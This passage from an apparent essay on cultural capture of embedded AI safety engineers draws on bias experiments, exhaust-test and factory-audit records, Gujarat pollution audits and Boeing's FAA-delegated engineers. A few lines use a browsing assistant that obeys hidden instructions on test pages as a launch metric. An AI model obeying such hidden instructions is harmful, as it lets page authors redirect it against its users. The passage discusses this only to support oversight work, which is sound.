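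Status also affects how people treat each other, even when it is arbitrary. In one experiment that Kwak cites, researchers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their trivia scores but in fact more or less at random, and other players offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. A team that builds a famous product has better grounds for its status than those players had, but its skill at building the product gives a safety engineer little evidence about whether it has judged a particular risk correctly.

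Relationships matter most between people who watch each other and expect to meet again. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who worked behind her and could see her, but only if their shifts overlapped enough. Nadia's teammates can see what she does each day and will have lunch with her tomorrow, while Ruth sees only a summary of her work.

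Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest when regulators resemble people in the industry, when the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can share, when the two sides know each other, and when the questions are technical and it is unclear who gains. Most of these conditions apply to a safety engineer in a leading AI company's product team. She has similar training to her colleagues and probably believes in the company's mission. She also often has to judge risks that nobody can measure well, and people rely more on those they trust when evidence can't settle a question.

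### Telling loyalty from pay

Kwak points out that a regulator who sides with an industry for money would change sides for a better offer. One who has come to identify with the industry would keep her opinions regardless of the offer, and can't easily say where they came from. A company could look for signs of which motive is influencing a safety engineer by changing her pay and her surroundings separately.

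| What happens | If pay drives her reports | If identification drives them |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth takes over Nadia's rating, but Nadia stays with the team | She starts to press old objections again | Little changes |
| Nadia moves to the central safety function's office, but Paul still rates her | Little changes | Her judgement slowly moves away from the team's |
| Someone asks her in confidence how large the risk is | She gives a higher figure than she filed | She gives the figure she filed |
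| She stays for three years with the same manager and the same pay rules | No steady trend | She objects less each year |

The predictions about tenure need the most care because a decline in objections over three years could have causes other than loyalty. Tirole also expected long relationships to make hidden favours easier, so favours could contribute to the decline. Engineers who find the host team's attitude intolerable may leave early, so that the longest-serving are those who agreed with it from the start. An engineer with three years' experience might also object less because she knows the product better. An investigator would have to follow the same people over time and compare their ratings with those of an engineer outside the team. Some loyalty could also appear in the first week, since Kwak cites experiments in which people favoured members of their own group even though the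 researchers had formed the groups arbitrarily.

Sincerity is only weak evidence that a belief came from loyalty, because money can produce sincere beliefs too. Moore and colleagues argue that people with a stake in a conclusion unintentionally look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. In later experiments, reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), participants with conflicting interests appeared to believe their own biased assessments. If Nadia sincerely thinks 5.5% is fine, the cause could be Paul's power over her rating, her friendship with the team or both. Whether she still thinks so after Ruth takes over the rating is better evidence. A belief that came only from pay should then weaken, though probably not right away, since she would have to admit to herself that she had been wrong.

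### When loyalty helps safety

Identifying with a product team doesn't have to make safety staff favour launch. *Social identity theory*, an encyclopaedia-style summary, distinguishes how strongly people identify with a group from what the group stands for, including its norms. If the browsing team takes pride in an assistant that nobody can hijack, an engineer who identifies with the team will look harder for hidden instructions. She also has a personal reason to prevent a scandal, because she would feel it as her own. Weisman et al. (2022), in *Antecedents of Organizational Identification*, a review of the research, note that studies have linked identification with many positive outcomes for employees.

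Nadia may also change the team. Engineers who sit beside her might start testing for hidden instructions without being asked. A company could check this by comparing how many safety problems people without a safety job report before and after she arrives. She would have more influence in a team of six than in a team of sixty, and more if Paul visibly respected her.

People belong to several groups at once, and Kwak describes research in which behaviour depended on which group a person had in mind at the time. He contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff probably join with strong views about protecting the environment. Moore, in an earlier essay on the auditing scandals, describes the common view that auditors used to see themselves as detectives and that trouble followed when this changed. Frequent meetings with other safety engineers might help someone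 who spends the rest of the week with a product team keep thinking of themselves as a safety engineer, though none of this research tested that arrangement.

### Capture as an accusation

Critics can also call any safety engineer who disagrees with them "captured." If Nadia says the assistant is safe, a critic can say she is captured. If she sincerely denies it, the critic can reply that captured people are sincere too, so nothing she says can disprove the claim.

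In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture from ordinary ideology, in which regulators act on their view of the world. He also warned that a bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad, and that bank deregulation had plausible arguments behind it. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. Wallach, who reviewed the 2013 book, was interested in how careful scholarship on capture gets used as a weapon in political arguments.

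Kwak's defence is that ignoring social influence would leave regulators with little protection except against bribery. He thinks experiments that isolate one cause are unlikely to be practical for regulatory policy. A company is in a better position to test for capture because it can show test results to a second engineer, set limits before anyone runs a test, and check records of who worked where and for how long. If a critic says in advance what pattern would show capture and what pattern would clear the engineer, the company can check the claim.

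The choice of second engineer matters too. Kwak mentions that people sometimes accuse the Environmental Protection Agency of being captured by environmental groups, and a central reviewer also belongs to a group, which may take pride in finding faults. If Ruth's staff rate 5.5% as a high risk and Nadia rates it as medium, the disagreement doesn't show which of them has drifted. An engineer from another company, or one who has never worked for either team, would be a better judge, particularly if she didn't know whose product she was reviewing.

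## Experiments and inspection records: do judges drift towards those they work with?

Researchers have measured how far accountants, vehicle inspectors, factory auditors and pollution auditors lean towards the people they work with. These judges all differ from embedded safety staff in important ways, but the researchers had evidence that outsiders to an AI company usually lack, such as a private estimate to compare with the public one, a second measurement of the same chimney, or one person's decisions in two workplaces.

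### Paid to be accurate

In a 2010 paper, Moore and colleagues reported three experiments on whether people believe their own biased assessments. In one, they put 112 people into groups of four, each made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. All four read the same briefing on E-Settle, a company up for sale. The buyer and the seller each named a value for it, and each agent either endorsed their own side's figure or suggested a change. Each agent then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The instructions asked for an impartial figure and offered an extra $3 to anyone who came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors. The panel's figure was $14 million.

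On average, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although favouring their own side in private could only lose them the bonus. The agents knew they had leaned towards their own side but underestimated how far. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, but their average was $3.6 million above the professors' figure, a gap that Moore and colleagues give as $2.9 million in their text.

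Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more as the sale price moved in their side's favour, and some depended on their buyer or seller to award them up to $10 of "future business". The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, and agents on the flat fee also leaned towards their side. It did affect their public reports. Only 17% of agents hoping for future business endorsed their side's figure outright, against about half of the others, and two-thirds of the changes they suggested made the figure more extreme. This fits the idea that being on a side affects what people believe, while pay mainly affects what they report.

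In another experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent $9 and varied how well agents knew the person they worked for. Some never met that person, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first chatted with them for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), but closeness made no significant difference. Agents who never met their buyer or seller leaned towards their side by $1.4 million on average and the rest by $3.5 million, a gap that could be chance. The null results for pay and closeness are weak evidence, because dividing 56 agents by side, and then by pay or closeness, leaves about nine in each group, which is enough to detect only a large effect.

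We can't tell whether the accuracy bonus reduced the bias, because every agent was eligible for it. The bonus was also only $3. A more informative result is that agents judged their own accuracy poorly. When Moore and colleagues let them bet on coming within $1.5 million of the professors, 57% of the agents in the closeness experiment took the bet, but only 25% of all agents were that close.

Because these experiments include private valuations, they can detect changed judgement. An agent who knew the fair value and only wanted to please the client would have given a biased figure in public and a fair one in private. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may instead have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just said publicly, but reply that working professionals would probably feel this pressure even more. Capture also has to last, and the experiments ended the same day,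 so they don't show whether the agents would still have been biased a month later.

An agent's job was to help one side, but a safety engineer is supposed to be impartial, and the remaining experiment comes closer to that. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. Half were told that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. If the role made no difference, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and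 they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Neither their age nor their years of experience affected the results.

These auditors gave only one set of answers, so the experiment can't show whether they changed their judgement or only withheld it. It did test advice that follows from Moore and colleagues' earlier paper on moral seduction, which is to work out your own figure before seeing the company's. Half the auditors did this, and it made no significant difference to their approvals. Nadia should probably still write down her own risk rating before she sees Paul's, because it leaves a record, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that it would protect her judgement.

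### The same inspector in a different garage

Many American states require car exhaust tests, which private garages often carry out. The garages want customers to come back, and a skilled mechanic can get a dirty car through by making temporary adjustments or testing a cleaner car in its place. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, studied more than three million tests from a northern state in 2003 and 2004. Of the 14,766 inspectors, they focused on 1,104 who had worked at more than one garage and together had done about 868,000 tests.

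The researchers first estimated how lenient each garage was from its other inspectors' tests, adjusting for each car's age, mileage and model. They then compared each of the 1,104 inspectors' pass rates at different garages. An inspector who moved to a garage with a pass rate ten percentage points higher raised their own pass rate by about 1.8 points. Other versions of the calculation gave 1 to 2 points. Inspectors therefore kept most of their own standard. But they passed 93% of cars on average, so a 1.8-point rise would cut failures by about a quarter.

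The shift happened almost at once. Pierce and Snyder found no significant difference between an inspector's first month at a new garage and later months, and they concluded that garages mainly influenced what inspectors did, rather than what they believed was right. That suggests inspectors were withholding their judgement. If they had gradually adopted a garage's view, as the auditor does in the theory of moral seduction, the effect should have grown over time. The evidence on timing is limited, because the records covered only two years and didn't show when inspectors had started their first jobs. Test records also can't show what an inspector privately thought of a car.

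The effect on inspectors was more than three times as strong at garages that did over 1,000 tests in the two years as at smaller ones, and much weaker for inspectors who had done over 1,000 tests themselves. The difference between corporate chains and other garages was not statistically significant, although Pierce and Snyder say in their abstract that the effect was also strongest at chains. If safety teams work the same way, a junior engineer who joins a large host team would be the most likely to adopt its standards.

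The inspectors chose when and where to move, so this was not an experiment. An inspector who was already becoming more lenient might have looked for a lenient garage. Pierce and Snyder also couldn't separate the influence of colleagues from that of pay or garage policy. Pierce, Snyder and Toffel later analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities and found that garages with more competitors passed more cars, so an inspector who moves to a garage with many competitors may become more lenient because customers could go elsewhere.

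A high pass rate doesn't prove cheating, since garages may use different equipment. Pierce and Snyder adjusted for this by comparing readings from nearly new cars, which almost always pass honestly. Their follow-up study, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, gives better evidence of manipulation. They found that when the state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

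Vehicle inspectors use a machine to test similar cars against a numerical limit, and those in the main study typically did hundreds of tests each. A safety engineer may see only a few launches a year, so an AI company couldn't reliably calculate Nadia's "pass rate" before and after she changed teams, though it could pool the records of many engineers who moved. Nadia also judges something her colleagues built, whereas vehicle inspectors judge customers' cars.

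### Going back to the same factory

Companies that buy from factories around the world hire private auditors to check whether those factories follow a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, asked what influences the number of violations these auditors report. According to Hugill, Short and Toffel's summary of the work, which covered nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers, auditors recorded fewer violations when the team had been to the supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, when all of them were men, and when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

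The finding about repeat visits is the most relevant to embedding. Toffel (2015) attributes it to individual auditors having audited the factory before. Familiarity could have made them more forgiving, but the factory might also have fixed the problems they reported the first time. A fair test would compare returning and new auditors at factories that had already had the same number of audits. Even then, a returning auditor might report less because she had learned which apparent violations were harmless. To rule that out, someone would have to inspect the factory independently, as outside engineers did in Gujarat.

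The finding about training makes it less likely that the innocent explanations account for everything. If low counts usually meant clean factories, better-trained auditors probably wouldn't find more violations, unless buyers sent them to the worst factories. Auditors with more professional experience recorded more violations, while those with more experience of one factory recorded fewer. A safety engineer who moves to a new host team every two years keeps her professional experience but starts again with unfamiliar colleagues, so this offers some support for rotation. It doesn't show how long a posting should last, and leniency in the garage records didn't grow after the first month.

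The result on team make-up is harder to apply. All-male teams recorded fewer violations than teams that included women, but buyers or auditing firms might have sent different teams to different factories. Mixed teams might also notice more, or be less willing to let something pass. In either of those cases, the reports depended partly on who did the inspecting, so a single engineer's report may be a poor measure of how safe a product is.

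Like the garage records, audit counts can show that people report fewer problems but not whether they notice fewer. The auditors were also visitors from outside firms, and a dissatisfied supplier or buyer could hire a different firm. A product manager can't replace a safety engineer as easily, but sees her every day.

### Changing who pays and checking the work

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure its pollution. The state's pollution control board can fine or close a plant on the basis of the report. Auditors and plants told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300 (at about 50 rupees to the dollar), while taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost around $800.

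Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test another arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules for two years.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
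| Payment | The plant paid, about $480 on average | A central pool paid a fixed $900 |
| Checks on readings | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700, $800 or $1,050, depending on accuracy |

Each change closed a loophole left by the others. Random assignment stopped plants from shopping for lenient auditors, and the fixed fee meant that auditors lost nothing by reporting honestly. Without the repeat checks, an auditor could still have taken a bribe on top of the larger fee.

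To measure how honest auditors had been under the old rules, Duflo and colleagues had the same colleges repeat readings at some of those plants near the end of the trial. For fine particles in the air, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Without the repeat readings, there would have been an innocent explanation for so many plants being just under the limit, because a plant that wants to save money might clean up only as much as the law requires.

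An AI company could look for the same pattern. If its limit allows a browsing assistant to obey hidden instructions on up to 2% of test pages, and the rate falls between 1.5% and 2% launch after launch, the team might be stopping work once it passes, or someone might be adjusting the test. Rerunning a random sample of the tests would show which.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, but they still misreported some. They put 39% of fine-particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

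Some audit firms, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both sets of rules. At plants under the new rules, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied. They evidently could measure pollution honestly, but whether they did depended on the rules. Auditors seem to have withheld what they knew, or in many cases invented readings, since some probably never took them. The comparison follows firms rather than individual auditors, however, and a firm might have sent different people to different plants.

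Duflo and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of each part of the new rules separately, because every plant in the group received the whole package. Two comparisons give hints, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution at these plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. At plants under the old rules, auditors were more accurate if a college had recently rechecked their work elsewhere, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. The extra money alone is an unlikely cause, because it would have given a firm more resources for all of its audits, yet the same firm reported differently at plants under the new and old rules.

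The new rules also reduced pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at the plants under the new rules about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution. It was concentrated in the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the board mainly penalised extreme violations. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also accounted for some of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Honest reports changed behaviour where someone was prepared to act on them, so a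 company that improved its safety reports but never delayed a launch because of them should expect a smaller effect.

A central safety function could copy much of this. Ruth could assign engineers to teams, pay them from a central budget, and have someone else rerun a fifth of their tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. They also warn that the results might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors.

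Gujarat's auditors were contractors who spent about three days a year at a plant, far less time than Nadia spends with her team or a resident nuclear inspector spends at a power station. Their dishonesty was also mostly commercial, because a lenient auditor could sell more reports. A safety engineer has one employer, so being lenient doesn't win her customers. It can earn her a reputation for being easy to work with, but that is probably worth less than a contract.

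### How far the findings reach

The laboratory experiments recorded what people privately believed when they had little at stake. Real livelihoods were at stake in the inspections, but nobody asked the inspectors what they privately thought. Strong evidence that people's judgement changes at work would require asking people with real stakes for their private views, ideally the same people before they join a host team and again a year later.

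Evidence from inside a single company is closer to the situation of embedded safety staff. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on two teams at a credit rating agency, a company that judges how likely borrowers are to repay. Both teams assessed the same kind of complex debt. The internal surveillance team's judgements were more accurate than those of the business-oriented ratings team, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so its overall commercial interest can't explain the difference. But the teams may have differed in skill or information as well as in closeness to the business.

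These results are a better guide to the direction of the effect in AI companies than to its size. Duflo and colleagues went to Gujarat after regulators, auditors and plants had all told them that the audits were unreliable, and Pierce and Snyder chose a market with a record of fraud. AI safety staff may resist pressure better, because many of them chose the work out of concern about the risks. But Moore's auditors showed a leaning after only reading whom they worked for, and most safety engineers have much stronger ties to their teams.

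These studies also can't show how often capture happens, because each measures an average across a group or a share of false readings. If sellers' agents overvalued a company by $3.6 million on average, most of them may have leaned a little or a few may have leaned a lot. Repeated measurements of the same people would show which. A company with embedded safety staff would have to change the arrangement if nearly everyone leaned a little, but if only a few leaned a lot, it could look for the teams or managers they had in common.

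## Boeing engineers who approve designs for the regulator

More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve some of their colleagues' designs and aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and led auditors, Congress and Boeing itself to examine how independent these engineers are, so there is a long public record of what the engineers say about their work.

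### A government job on a Boeing salary

Under Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees called unit members approve engineering designs, witness tests and inspect parts for the FAA. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which Congress required and which was completed in 2024, a unit member performing one of these tasks is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give unit members enough authority and ensure that neither interference nor their other duties affect the work.

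The FAA depends heavily on the Boeing engineers who approve designs on its behalf. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*, manufacturers' employees routinely do over 90% of the certification work on large aircraft projects. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, for about 1,500 unit members. In testimony published by Senator Cantwell (2024) in *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*, Javier de Luis, an MIT aerospace lecturer who served on the panel, said he expects some form of delegation to last forever because the leading experts on a new technology work for the manufacturers.

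A unit member has more formal power than Nadia, who can object to a launch but can't stop it. Boeing needs the unit member's approval, and only the FAA can overrule her. But Boeing decides her raises, her promotions and whether she keeps her job in a downturn, so she depends on her managers much as Nadia depends on Paul.

### Who supervised them

Until 2021 Boeing did not keep the office that ran the unit separate from its design engineers and business units. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA alleged that employees in two units at the South Carolina site, where Boeing builds the 787, reported to managers outside the approved structure between November 2017 and July 2019. The FAA also alleged that Boeing put undue pressure on unit members there, or interfered with them, between September 2018 and May 2019.

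Boeing agreed in February 2021 to pay $1,217,854 to settle two such cases. Under the FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022), the allegations count as a history of violations if Boeing breaks the rules again. After further investigating whether the evidence was adequate, the FAA dropped one allegation, that Boeing had retaliated against a unit manager for reporting undue pressure. No court weighed the evidence for the rest because the two sides settled.

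In 2019 Boeing announced that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer, and in 2021 it separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and business units. The unit now sits under a chief aerospace safety officer, a post created in 2021 that resembles the head of a central safety function. In 2022 Boeing appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. It also grouped those with the most certification work under supervisors who had regulatory experience.

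Congress also passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve each unit member and to assign them safety advisers from its own staff, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). The law was meant to restore direct FAA supervision from January 2022. Two months earlier, in the hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementation of Aviation Safety Reform* (2024), Cantwell said she did not believe the FAA was ready. By August 2022, the Boeing executive in charge of the unit said that every member had at least one named contact at the FAA.

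The FAA's expert panel found in 2024 that some engineers in the unit still reported to their old supervisors after the reporting lines changed, and had little or no contact with the new ones. It also found that Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. An organisation chart may therefore not show who embedded staff actually report to.

### What unit members told Boeing and the FAA

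Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Boeing surveyed the engineers in this unit in 2016, while it was developing the MAX, and that about a third were concerned about interference. The survey's wording was "potential undue pressure" from managers, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee released the results after the MAX crashes.

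Three more rounds of questions followed.

| Year | Who asked | Who answered | Pressure or interference | Fear of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Boeing | About 600 (60% of about 1,000) | 40.1% or 44%, depending on the press report | 37.1% |
| 2021 | The FAA, in interviews | 32 of about 1,400 | 35% | No separate figure |
| 2022 | An outside firm that Boeing hired | About 710 (71% of about 1,000) | 13.9% | 24.1% |

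The two figures for 2019 may come from different questions. Gates, in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*, writes that 44% reported undue pressure from management, while Aviation Week gives 40.1% for people who encountered interference or thought they had.

The FAA interviewed only 32 people in 2021, so 35% means about 11 of them. Even if the FAA had picked them at random, the true share among all unit members could be anywhere from about 20% to 52%. Bloomberg's Levin, in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, noted that it was unclear how representative they were. The figure also covers more than pressure from managers, because the FAA counted anyone whose experiences suggested that the environment did not support independence. The interviewees' descriptions are more useful than the percentage. Some said that the pressure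 was not always overt and could come from other engineers who wanted to stay on schedule. One said that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing". Another was "very aware that my bringing up issues is not appreciated".

Boeing hired Integrity Lab, a firm founded by the Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes, for the 2022 survey. The firm worked with the FAA on the questions. About 49% of respondents thought interference was becoming less of a problem, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was getting worse. Some of the 45% may never have faced interference, so that figure doesn't measure how many still did.

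Soltes said that in similar surveys of large multinational companies about 20% of employees fear retaliation, which makes 24% look ordinary. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called the 24% figure "a terrible result". Dostert has the better argument, because fear does more damage among people whose job includes rejecting their colleagues' work, and most employees of a multinational don't have that job.

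At least part of the improvement since 2019 is probably real. Missing answers can't explain the whole fall in reported interference, though people who feared Boeing might have ignored a survey that it commissioned. If those who did not answer in 2019 resembled those who did, about 400 unit members in 1,000 had experienced interference. In 2022 about 100 people reported it and 290 did not answer, so even if all 290 had experienced it, the total would be about 390.

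Other explanations are harder to exclude. Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself, and the questions changed. Experienced engineers left during the pandemic, and the FAA complained in 2021 that Boeing was replacing them with people who lacked the expertise. Those who left may have met more interference than those who stayed, and newcomers who rarely challenge a design will seldom meet interference. However, Soltes found that people who perceived interference mostly cited past examples, which supports Boeing's claim of progress.

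### What the auditors and the expert panel found

In 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, concluded that Boeing's process and structure did not ensure that the engineers who approve designs for the regulator were adequately independent. The inspector general cited documented cases in which Boeing managers pressed for a quick finding that a design complied with the rules, "without sufficient time to perform a review". He recommended that the FAA examine possible conflicts of interest when the engineers who assess a design also finalise its details. He also criticised the FAA, whose own engineers worked under pressure to meet certification schedules.

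The 2024 expert panel had more evidence. Its members read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA staff. They found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had left some, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". The company uses furlough rankings to help decide whom to send home first when work runs short.

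One weakness was that an engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, could take part in the yearly audit of how well she performed the FAA's tasks. Elsewhere, managers who set pay and promotions might also investigate safety reports from their own part of the company. Some unit members said that their bosses treated them differently after they raised concerns, or that they were given new assignments they had not asked for. The panel asked Boeing for measures of whether its reforms were working, and Boeing produced none.

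Executive pay gave managers little reason to protect unit members. Product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022. De Luis told the Senate that when the panel asked workers which safety metric they were working towards, they could name only production metrics. That fits goal displacement, though he was describing Boeing's workforce in general.

The panel's report does not give the number of people who described each problem, so it can't show how common retaliation was. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. People with a grievance may have been more eager to talk, which would bias the findings the other way.

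The reforms also made some unit members and other engineers reluctant to discuss compliance with each other, because Boeing staff could mistake a heated discussion for interference. The panel wanted unit members to be free to mentor colleagues. Najmedin Meshkati, an engineering professor on the panel, praised closeness for a different group, the human factors specialists, who study how pilots use a cockpit. They had worked beside the designers of the 757 and 767, and he thought their work suffers when a company separates them from engineers. If Boeing protected unit members by keeping them out of early conversations, it would lose the main benefit of embedding.

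### Complaints that took more than a year

DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024) reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had passed to the FAA. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average. Before June 2023, Boeing took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. After it rewrote its manual, it took no more than seven days, but it still left out details that the FAA needed.

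Such delays make it riskier to complain. A unit member who reports a manager in January may go through one or two pay reviews under the same management before the FAA decides whether she was right. In the 2022 survey, about 100 people said they had encountered or perceived interference, three times the number of allegations in the auditors' file. The two figures may cover different periods, and one incident can affect several people, but the gap suggests that much of the interference is never formally reported.

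The auditors also looked at the final inspection, after which a new aircraft gets its airworthiness certificate. FAA managers told them that unit members were most likely to face pressure at this stage, because Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without the certificate. When unit members did these inspections, Boeing could present an aircraft at any time, and the delivery schedule might leave too little time to check it. The FAA had taken the task back for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, and it made Boeing schedule inspections in advance. An AI company could copy that rule with little effort by requiring notice before a launch review, so that Nadia doesn't get a finished model the evening before release.

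In August 2023 FAA officials asked their superiors to return the task to Boeing. The official who drafted the request believed quality was steadily improving. But the auditors analysed that official's own data on the 737 and found that the average number of problems per inspection rose by about 0.09 a month from December 2020 to July 2023, or nearly three in total. The rise may reflect closer inspection rather than worse aircraft, but the data don't show improvement. The managers behind the request also did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure.

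In January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 in flight. The FAA had still not returned the task when the auditors reported that October. The official who saw an improvement worked for the FAA, so dependence on a Boeing manager for pay can't explain the optimism.

### Telling pressure from capture

Most of this evidence shows pressure rather than capture, and some of the clearest accounts describe people who resisted the pressure. One unit member told the FAA in 2021, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it."

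According to SPEEA (2024), the union that represents many Boeing engineers, two unit members insisted in 2022 that Boeing redo an analysis of the computer networks on the 777 and 787 to follow new FAA guidance. Managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. After almost six months the engineers won, with the FAA's support, and Boeing repeated the analysis. Both engineers then received identical negative performance reviews. The union says their manager admitted he had marked them down at the request of the 777 and 787 managers who had lost the argument. One engineer quit. The other filed a complaint, which Boeing told him did not meet the legal definition of interference or retaliation.

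This account comes only from the union, which was trying to win a dispute with Boeing. If it is accurate, the company punished two engineers who had done their job, although the safety rule still prevailed. The lasting damage may have been to their colleagues, who could see what happened to engineers who held firm. De Luis told the Senate that the panel had found "a very real fear of retribution and payback if you held your ground".

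Some unit members may have responded to that fear by keeping quiet. In its 2021 letter, the FAA wrote that Boeing's culture "appears to hamper" them from communicating openly with the agency, and the panel found that some employees hesitated to report safety concerns. This is evidence of withheld judgement, though neither source gives an example of a unit member approving a design they privately thought was unsafe. The rushed reviews in the 2021 audit are a different problem, because an engineer without time to check a design may not have formed an opinion about it.

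The fall from 40% to 14% could mean that Boeing had stopped interfering, or that more unit members had come to see designs as the design engineers do. Surveys about pressure can't distinguish these explanations because they don't detect changes in judgement. Complaints can't either, since they come from people who still disagree.

The MAX is ambiguous evidence of capture. The Boeing engineers who assessed the safety of its new flight control software failed to flag fatal flaws, possibly because they were captured. But de Luis argued that Boeing had deliberately hidden the design, and that if enough people had seen it, somebody would have objected to a system that could crash the aircraft when one sensor failed. Cantwell replied that whistleblowers had warned about it and nobody had listened. Lack of information, overruled objections and captured judgement may all have contributed, and each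 would need a different remedy.

FAA managers who wanted unit members to resume final inspections argued that they could not judge Boeing's reforms otherwise. When the unit members resume, the FAA could randomly assign finished aircraft to them or to its own inspectors for a few months and compare how many problems each group finds.

### Choosing who approves

A manager who can't persuade a unit member may look for somebody else to approve the work. FAA staff told the expert panel that Boeing had sometimes reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Those unit members were overruled rather than captured, but if this happened often, a unit member might reasonably stop spending six months on an argument that her managers could settle by calling the FAA.

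Boeing also had a say in who became a unit member. The Everett Herald reported an FAA complaint that Boeing's appointment panels had not assessed candidates independently. Many panels included the candidate's direct manager and a mentor. Some appointees lacked certification experience or did not know the technical requirements. None of this shows that managers picked people for being agreeable, and the loss of experienced staff is enough to explain the weak appointments. Still, a manager who chooses the approver has less need to pressure that person later, and an inexperienced engineer is less likely to challenge a senior designer. Similarly, Pierce and Snyder found that American garages had much less effect on inspectors who had done many tests.

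Contractors are also exposed because a company can let them go more easily than its own staff. Contractors in Boeing's unit felt that the scrutiny of their jobs depended on positive reports, according to ArcaMax's article on the panel's April 2024 testimony, *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*.

The FAA's power to approve each unit member makes it harder for Boeing to fill the unit with agreeable people. It does less to prevent reassignment, because a manager can move an engineer who raises objections to other work without appointing anyone new. To find out whether that happens, the FAA could compare how often unit members change assignments in the six months after refusing an approval and in the six months after granting one. It would need records of refusals as well as approvals, and would have to allow for engineers who asked to move.

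## Official inquiries into spaceflight and bank failures

Most of what outsiders know about Boeing's unit members comes from surveys and interviews. After a disaster, investigators can often read old e-mails and work out who knew what, and when. They did so after NASA lost two space shuttles, after JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, and after Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In each organisation, the people who checked the work depended on those they checked for their budgets or careers.

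### The safety staff nobody mentioned

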